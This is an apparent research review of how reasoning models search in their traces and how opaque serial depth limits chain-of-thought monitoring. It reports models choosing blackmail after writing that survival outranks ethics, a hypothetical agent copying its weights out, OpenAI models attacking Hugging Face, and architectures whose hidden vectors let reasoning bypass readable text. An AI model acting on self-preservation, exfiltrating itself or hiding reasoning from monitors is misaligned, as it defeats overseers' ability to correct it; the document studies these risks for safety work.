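Many checks in a trace leave the answer unchanged. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on mathematics problems and marked every place where the model had reached a possible answer. They call the text between consecutive answers a reflection. Over 90 per cent of reflections ended with the same answer or another correct one, and usually fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer took up between 17 and 48 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

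The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, though a sensible search would reflect more on the hard ones. When Kang and colleagues trained two other models on traces with six candidate answers instead of one, accuracy rose by about four points. Nearly all of the gain came from the first answer being right more often.

This is strong evidence against the popular view that a model corrects itself by reconsidering at the last minute. It is weaker evidence against search, because the study counts only what happens after the first complete answer. If a model tries three methods, abandons two and reaches its first answer with the third, the study doesn't count that search.

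Reflection can also fail to correct the original fault. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) gave models an open-ended task and asked them to reflect on their failures and try again. Success rates rose, but in 85 per cent of 567 attempts the model repeated the same type of failure.

In some models, the wording of a trace can set off backtracking. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's traces. Starting the trace with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led to backtracking and more checks, and the models' choice of strategy depended more on irrelevant wording than on the structure of the problem. Such backtracking starts before the model has evaluated anything, but it still improved results in mathematics, so the checks were somewhat useful.

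Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, make the broadest criticism. They call an exploration systematic if it reaches a solution, every step is legal, and every step helps to find a solution or rule out an alternative. In one test, models had to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). QwQ-32B repeated the same loop of failed attempts 90 times and ran out of tokens.

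Lu and colleagues also explain why such wandering can go unnoticed. Suppose a problem is a tree of depth d with m solutions, and at each decision the model has a probability q of not overlooking the branch it needs. The chance of finding at least one solution is then

1 − (1 − qᵈ⁻¹)ᵐ

With q = 0.9 and eight solutions, this is 99.98 per cent at depth 5, 69 per cent at depth 20 and 12 per cent at depth 40, so a model could solve almost all small problems and still fail on large ones. When six models, including OpenAI's o3, had to list every distinct ordering of a set with repeated items, all of them missed more as the number of orderings grew.

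Those models date from early 2025, and newer ones may wander less. The definition is also strict. It would exclude a program that proposes random answers and tests each one, even though such a program is certainly searching. Repeated visits and missed branches are signs of inefficient search. They would be evidence that the model isn't searching only if its judgements didn't affect where it went next.

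### Replacing and deleting sentences

Researchers can test for such effects by changing a trace and observing what follows. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a distilled 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on ten difficult mathematics problems. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, averaging 144 sentences per trace. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They compared the final answers from the two sets, counting continuations from before the sentence only if the model replaced it with one that meant something different.

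One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The trace starts by counting four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Deleting a later line of arithmetic might make little difference, because the model would probably write it again, but a sentence that proposes converting the number another way could change the rest of the trace.

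Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, generally changed the distribution of final answers more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Certain attention heads in later layers also focused on these planning and doubting sentences, and disabling those heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random ones. So at least some of the changes of direction in a trace affect the final answer.

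Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, show that simpler edits can be misleading. If someone deletes a sentence, the model may write the same idea again later, so the deletion seems to have no effect. The team therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace. They also compared handwritten insertions with sentences the model could have written at the same point. In a scenario where a model can blackmail someone, 24.5 per cent of the handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11.4 per cent of the model's own sentences. An experiment that changes "too high" to "promising" by hand could therefore underestimate how much the judgement matters.

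The same method showed that some judgements in a trace have little effect on the model's decision, so a reader who takes them literally can misidentify what drove it. Some models wrote that their own survival took precedence over ethics and then chose blackmail. Removing such statements barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, while removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a clearer effect.

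Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from reasoning traces for four-in-a-row and found that the chosen move depended mainly on shallow parts of the search tree. This supports the myopic model, although deletion may understate the role of the deeper parts if the language model can work them out again.

Another approach is to intervene on the network's internal evaluation of its reasoning. *ChainSearch* (2026) trained small transformers on Countdown traces from a version of A*. A probe could detect from their activations whether the reasoning was on the right track, but pushing the activations in the "correct" direction did not reliably improve the reasoning. The information the probe detected may not control the network's next step, or researchers may not have found the right way to change it.

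These experiments suggest that reasoning models search in their traces, but shallowly and with much wasted text. The evidence on the third condition is still indirect. Bogdan and colleagues replaced whole sentences, which can change the plan as well as the judgement, and their model learned its habits by imitating a model trained with rewards. A cleaner experiment would use a model trained directly with rewards and change only its judgements, in wording it might have produced itself.

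### New abilities or likelier ones

Even if models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) search, their base models may already have been able to do so. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. RLVR models did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

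The trained models solved almost no competition problems that their base models could not. The base models also gave the trained models' traces a high probability, which suggests that the base models could have written those traces themselves. Some of the base models' own correct traces were already long and reflective. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on the traces of a stronger one, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

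One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. By this measure, one trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model for every k up to 1,024. But Yue and colleagues had checked some traces by hand and found at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 hard school problems that the base model solved, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the whole result.

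A more basic objection is that the training rewards success on problems the model can already solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem is practically certain to solve it within 256 attempts. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. In one run, between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, single-attempt accuracy rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

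A falling total can therefore hide real gains. During ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, though more problems went from solvable to unsolved. Updating the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. Wrong answers received a reward of −1, so training could presumably still push the model away from its failed approaches. Under GRPO, a group of all-wrong attempts gives no learning signal, because every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero.

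Cai and colleagues addressed this gap with help from a stronger teacher model. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on the teacher's solutions, and then used ordinary GRPO. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while standard RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's traces deliberately included reflection and several approaches, so some of the gain may come from distillation.

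The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves individual skills the model already has, which makes it more likely to complete long solutions. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and training raises the success rate for each step from 80 to 95 per cent. The chance of getting all 50 right rises from about 1 in 70,000 to about 1 in 13. Given 256 attempts, the model would almost certainly fail before training and succeed after it, without having learned any new kind of step.

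*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly describes RLVR as mostly sharpening performance where the base model already succeeds, though it may add something new near the edge of the model's competence. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes treating three training goals separately: preserving rare solutions, making good ones reliable and discovering new ones.

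In judging whether a model searches when people use it, how often it searches matters more than when it learned to. A base model that backtracks usefully once in a hundred attempts behaves very differently from a trained model that does so by default, though their forward passes may look much alike. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR improves results by changing which outputs the model favours, while its internal representations of arithmetic errors stay much the same. Someone who compared only those representations could miss the change in how the model behaves over a whole trace.

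### Traces that outsiders cannot see

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with public weights or readable traces. Chen and colleagues could analyse only 14 of the 27 models in the four-in-a-row tournament, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic return summaries that leave out intermediate steps. A summary may omit candidates that the model considered and dropped. Without the full trace, outsiders also cannot change a sentence in it and let the model continue from there.

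Outside researchers can still vary how much reasoning a model does and measure the results, as in the comparison of GPT-OSS-120B at two levels of effort. But when the trace is hidden, better play at higher effort could come from a wider search, more careful calculation or several independent guesses. At present, only the developers can run the full test on their own strongest models.

A complete trace can also leave out what caused the model to turn back or carry on. Macar and colleagues gave a distilled model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and studied traces that never mentioned the hint. The word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen the hint, so the hint had made the model less likely to reconsider, though the text did not show this. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models which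 reason in hidden vectors, and so leave no written trace, also compare candidates and revise their choices.

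## How much computation can escape the readable text

A supporter of certificates can accept that a loop may search when no single pass does, and still argue that such a search must extend over several passes, and that the main thing carried from one pass to the next is a token, which people can read. Inspectors would rule out a search in the short computation behind each token, and monitors would read the text for signs of a longer search. For example, an agent that planned to copy its own weights to an outside computer would have to write down its options and its reasons for rejecting some of them, so someone could read the plan and stop it.

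The passes also share a cache, but in a standard transformer this weakens the defence only slightly. Cached results can only move up through the layers, so no chain of steps that bypasses the tokens can be deeper than a single pass, however long the text is.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues made this argument in a 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quote its central idea as "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". A hard task here is one that needs many steps in sequence. A forward pass can still compare many candidates in parallel without any of them appearing in the text.

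There is good evidence that the constraint works in practice. In experiments by Emmons and colleagues in 2025, models struggled to hide their behaviour from a monitor on tasks they could do well only with a written trace. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' traces was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*).

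Most of the evidence against the defence concerns how long it will last. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, 2026) reports that models reason better without a trace when their base models predict text more accurately, and after some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can also make a model better at controlling what its trace contains. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces. In theory, a transformer can hide a computation in ordinary-looking text so well that no monitor could detect it.

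### Counting the steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turned the argument into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no interpretable intermediate step. To measure it, they treat the network as a circuit. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Gates that can work at the same time count as one step. The depth of a function f is then

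Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (the longest path in C)

where C ranges over the circuits that compute f and have a size at most polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without the size limit, a giant table listing the output for every possible input would make any network look shallow.

The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums.

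| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9, although the network performs 47 operations in all. The 9 is an upper bound taken from the circuit the network already uses, because finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable.

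For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the input and output tokens as readable and nothing else. The bound then covers one forward pass on a text of T tokens:

| Model | Upper bound | At the longest text the model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

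The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds 8 to 20 steps. Most of the thousands of steps just add up long lists of numbers in matrix multiplications, so they leave less room for planning than the total may suggest.

The differences between architectures are much larger. L is the number of layers, D is the length of each vector, and T is the number of tokens or hidden steps. The last column shows how many times a result could go through a layer without appearing as text, assuming 50 layers and 1,000 steps and ignoring the logarithms.

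| Architecture | Growth of the bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes tokens | L (log T + log D) | 50 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 1,050 |
| Chain of hidden vectors | L T (log T + log D) | 50,000 |

In a recurrent network, a result can move to the next token or up a layer, but never back down. A chain of hidden vectors feeds the top layer's output back to the bottom layer at every step, so all 1,000 passes form a single opaque computation. If a model can also store activations and read them in later conversations, the number of layers and tokens no longer limits its depth.

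### Which steps count as readable

All these figures depend on which steps count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to whoever does the calculation. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the step alone, or asking whether training pushed the step to resemble human writing. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, fix a rule. The team, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted one that a developer could apply before training begins. A step counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

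- The model first learned to produce outputs at this point by imitating text or other media that people understand.
- Nobody has since added new kinds of output, such as hidden vectors or invented tokens.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data.

The rule gives the following verdicts:

| Intermediate step | Readable? |
|---|---|
| An ordinary trace | Yes |
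| A trace that reinforcement learning has made hard to understand | Yes |
| Text memories, or text messages between agents | Yes |
| Invented tokens with no human meaning | No |
| The average of several tokens' vectors | No |
| Text trained to encode a network's activations | No |

The second row is a weakness for the readability defence, which requires people to understand the text as well as see it. Sheffield and colleagues accept this weakness because nobody can know before training how legible a trace will remain. They considered requiring legible traces, but feared that developers would then train models to write tidy text that no longer reflected the models' reasoning. The rule also does not account for training that makes a model do in one forward pass what it used to write out in several steps, because the pass gets no deeper.

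They call the resulting measure NLS depth. It allows any function of two 32-bit numbers as a gate, so its values are lower than those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, it is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, vectors of 1,152 numbers and a limit of 32,768 tokens, which gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A detailed count by Sheffield and colleagues gives 1,954, less than half the earlier bound of 4,490 for the same model.

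Across open models, NLS depth has grown slowly. It rises roughly with the number of active parameters (those used for each token) to the power 0.26, so a model with 16 times as many is only about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and developers keep dividing it between model size and data as they do now, depth would double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Developers have added serial computation mainly by letting models write more text, which people can read.

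Some of the larger values are weak evidence about reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a small normalization procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run takes about 100 steps, which adds about 12,200 steps in total. The procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it could hardly hide a plan. Sheffield and colleagues regard counting these steps as a flaw in their definition. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, an open Chinese model whose recurrent layers also raise its depth. Such layers usually process one token at a time, but a circuit can compute the same result with much less depth, so the increase is moderate.

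### A model that revises a whole page at once

DiffusionGemma, a Google model, shows how much can depend on which steps are treated as readable. It fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 forward passes, rather than writing one token after another. After each revision, the next pass receives the current tokens and, for every position, a vector that mixes the tokens the model predicts are likely there. When the canvas is finished, the model adds it to the text and starts another.

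Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated its opaque serial depth in two ways:

| What counts as readable | Upper bound | Compared with the matching Gemma 4 model |
|---|---|---|
| Only finished canvases | 608,016 | 28.6 times |
| The state after every revision as well | 23,571 | 1.1 times |

The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the first figure is typically about three times too high. Even so, the two answers differ greatly for the same network doing the same work.

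The team first restricted the vectors to tokens with a probability above 3 per cent at each position. This did not reduce the model's scores in mathematics, science and programming. The team then compared the remaining tokens with the final text, using 800 user prompts. Even in the first revisions, more than 85 per cent of these tokens matched or resembled a token at the same or a nearby position in the final text. Most of the information carried between passes therefore seems to consist of guesses at the final wording.

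A monitor that read only the final text did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4, but individual cases were less reassuring. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the explanation. The model at first gave about equal weight to a one-digit and a two-digit answer, and laid out the words after it to fit both. It then settled on 9, worked out the explanation further along the canvas, and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. The finished text contains the correct answer followed by an explanation, with no sign of the earlier attempts.

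In another case, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers and then replaced it, so the later numbers depended on a digit missing from the finished text. Engels and colleagues compare holding two sequences at once to beam search, which keeps several partial answers open. So far they have seen the model do this only to settle spacing, not to weigh different plans.

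DiffusionGemma would still have a high depth under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, because its vectors did not start out as human text. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that interpreting hidden states can fully replace reading a trace, and expect it to work less well as models grow. Engels and colleagues also warn that their result depends on details of this model, particularly a design that pushes its vectors towards those of real tokens. Further reinforcement learning might remove that advantage.

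### Changes of mind between two tokens

Huginn, an open model with 3.5 billion parameters, writes text in the usual way but can do much more computation before each token. It has two layers at the start, a block of four layers that it repeats, and two layers at the end. With 30 repetitions, the computation passes through 124 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight.

In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Jasmine Cui and Charles Ye gave Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions, each with the options in 25 different orders. Training had stopped the model's loop at random points, so its final layers could turn the state after any repetition into a proper answer. This let Cui and Ye record the probability the model assigned to each option after every repetition.

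The probabilities usually started roughly even. One option then took the lead, often the one closest in meaning to the question. For example, when asked what starfish are, given that they aren't fish, the model first favoured "fish" and later switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three repetitions in a row and a different one later did the same and became the final answer. This happened in 32 per cent of cases with plausible wrong options. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer most similar to the question, and in 52 per cent the new choice was correct. Accuracy was higher in cases with backtracking.

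Huginn's probabilities also kept changing for longer on harder questions, with 54 per cent more repetitions when the wrong options were plausible than when they were absurd. When no option was correct, the probabilities never settled firmly on one.

These results look like a search that does not appear in the text, but the evidence is incomplete. The question supplied the candidates, and equal probabilities at the start could mean that the model had not yet computed anything. Nobody changed the model's preference partway through to see whether the later steps responded, as one could by editing a judgement in a written trace. The results also come from only one fairly small model. Still, an inspector who treats each forward pass as a single step would miss all of these reversals.

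### Several paths in one vector

A different design, Coconut, from Hao and colleagues, keeps the usual network but feeds the top layer's output straight back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. It does this for a fixed number of steps before the model writes its answer. The output is a vector, so it can hold a mixture of several options rather than the single one a token can name.

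In the earlier graph, with edges S→A, S→B, A→C, B→D and D→T, a depth-first search that chose A first needed seven tokens to get from S to T, including the dead end at C. A chain of hidden vectors could hold A and B after the first step, C and D after the second, and T after the third. This would be a breadth-first search that explores every branch in parallel. Several theoretical papers have shown that such chains can solve problems like reachability more effectively than chains of written tokens, and Hao and colleagues suggested that Coconut does follow several paths at once.

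Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found evidence against that suggestion. They trained small language models with Coconut and a related method, CODI, and gave each model six hidden steps. On ProsQA, a logic test designed to require search, the smaller Coconut model got 98.0 per cent right, compared with 74.2 per cent for a model trained to write its reasoning and 76.0 per cent for one trained to answer at once. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the hidden steps short or removed them, the Coconut and CODI models almost always gave the same answers.

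They then trained models that could answer directly, with written reasoning or with hidden steps, so that all three modes had the same training data. On ProsQA and a similar test, Coconut scored exactly the same with hidden steps as when answering directly, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The apparent benefit of the hidden steps had come from the training. The models may still have searched while reading the prompt, but these tests provide no evidence that they searched in the hidden steps.

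In arithmetic, the models did need their hidden steps, and much of the content of those steps was readable. One problem asked for the total time spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Translating the vectors from the hidden steps into their most likely tokens produced 30, 40 and 70, the results of the three calculations. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could recover a complete correct solution for up to 65 to 93 per cent of correct answers, depending on the model. Without knowing the solution in advance, they could find and verify one for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This is a problem for monitoring, since people most need to see the reasoning when it has gone wrong.

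### One pass as a choice of unit

In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained a simpler looped network to decide whether a directed graph contains a route between two nodes. The network applies a single transformer layer repeatedly, and a mask lets each node take in information only from neighbouring nodes. Each repetition can therefore carry information at most one edge further, so after four repetitions, information from the starting node can have travelled at most four edges.

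With enough repetitions, the network solved routes of up to eight edges almost perfectly, although it had trained only on routes of one to five edges. Its accuracy fell to chance when it had one repetition fewer than the route had edges. It failed on 10-edge routes regardless of the number of repetitions, but wider versions succeeded more often. The mask is partly responsible for the strict match between edges and repetitions, because it makes a faster solution impossible. Chen used no such mask on two other tasks, evaluating nested logical expressions and working out family relationships from shuffled sentences, and accuracy rose gradually with more repetitions.

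Chen also tried rewarding the network for a correct answer after every repetition, but it learned to guess, so its early answers did not reliably show its progress. After a single repetition, it answered about 65 to 70 per cent of questions about routes of 12 edges correctly, even though no information could have travelled that far. It also lost the ability to solve routes of 10 edges.

A certificate for one repetition of Chen's layer would be correct and easy to check, because the layer only passes information to neighbouring nodes. But the complete forward pass explores the graph from the starting node and outputs whether it reached the target. We learn as little about the whole pass from certifying one repetition as about a written trace from certifying one pass. The same is true of Huginn's block of four layers.

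A forward pass is therefore only one possible unit of inspection. It suits ordinary transformers because each pass ends in a readable token. Opaque serial depth suggests a more general unit that covers everything between one readable point and the next. For Huginn, that means all 30 repetitions together, and for Coconut the whole hidden chain. If several agents exchanged hidden vectors instead of messages, the unit would have to include all the agents. A certificate for a larger unit comes closer to what the readability defence requires, but is much harder to obtain.

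### What is known about the leading models

The question became urgent in September 2026, when The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repeats some of its layers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Other critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry standard. Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report changes of this kind (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

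Pachocki replied that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers also said that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka thought a looped design was highly likely, but noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it. He added that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit Pachocki's statement equally well.

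If the statement is right, Astra is far shallower than a long chain of hidden vectors, which could be a thousand times as deep as a single pass. But a factor of two still matters, because ordinary scaling takes three to four years to double the depth. Sheffield and colleagues add that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

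In OpenAI's tests, Astra's traces were harder to monitor than those of earlier models, but the cause is unclear. Raschka attributes the decline mainly to shorter traces, which a more capable model would write anyway because it makes fewer mistakes. Pachocki said in September that monitoring was becoming harder for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture. His team's November study partly supports this, since it lists better text prediction and reinforcement learning as causes, but it also lists some architectural changes.

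Some publicly known models loop their layers. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model, runs its 22 layers twice, and ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layers' worth of computation per token. Each repetition normally keeps its own cache. If the repetitions shared one, the first repetition at a new token could use results from the last repetition at earlier tokens, and the opaque depth would grow with the length of the text. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the cache to save memory, but the model performed worse, so they released the version with separate caches.

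Researchers are also working on ways to send hidden vectors from one token to the next without giving up the text. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine each new token with the final hidden vector of the previous pass. If e is the vector for the token and h the hidden vector, the next input is

(W₁h) ⊙ σ(W₂e)

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. The token acts as a filter on the hidden vector. In a model the size of Gemma 3 1B, with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, a token can carry at most 18 bits. A vector of 1,152 numbers with 16 bits each has room for 18,432.

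Wang and colleagues stress that the extra channel adds no serial depth in the usual sense, since writing T tokens with L layers takes on the order of T × L serial steps with or without it. This is correct, but in an ordinary transformer the chain of steps must pass through a readable token after every L steps. With the extra channel, all T × L steps can bypass the text while the model still writes a normal-looking trace.

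The method adds less than 1 per cent to the computation per token when the model runs. In tests with a billion parameters, it improved results about as much as training on 1.5 times as much text. The models also wrote shorter traces before they were trained further to follow instructions. The main obstacle is training, because each step needs the hidden vector from the previous step, and processing a text token by token would be slow. Wang and colleagues instead run the network over the whole text two or three times, and only late in training. With only two runs, the feedback became unstable on long outputs, but using three runs in 3 per cent of the batches fixed this. A follow-up, *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), also gives the next pass access to the outputs of individual parts of the previous one.

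There is no public evidence that a leading commercial model uses such a channel, but outsiders would struggle to tell because the text would look the same. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report NLS depth, which they can calculate before training. To protect trade secrets, a company could give the figure as a multiple of the depth of a model with a public architecture. OpenAI's statement has nearly this form, but it compares Astra with GPT-4, whose depth OpenAI has never published.
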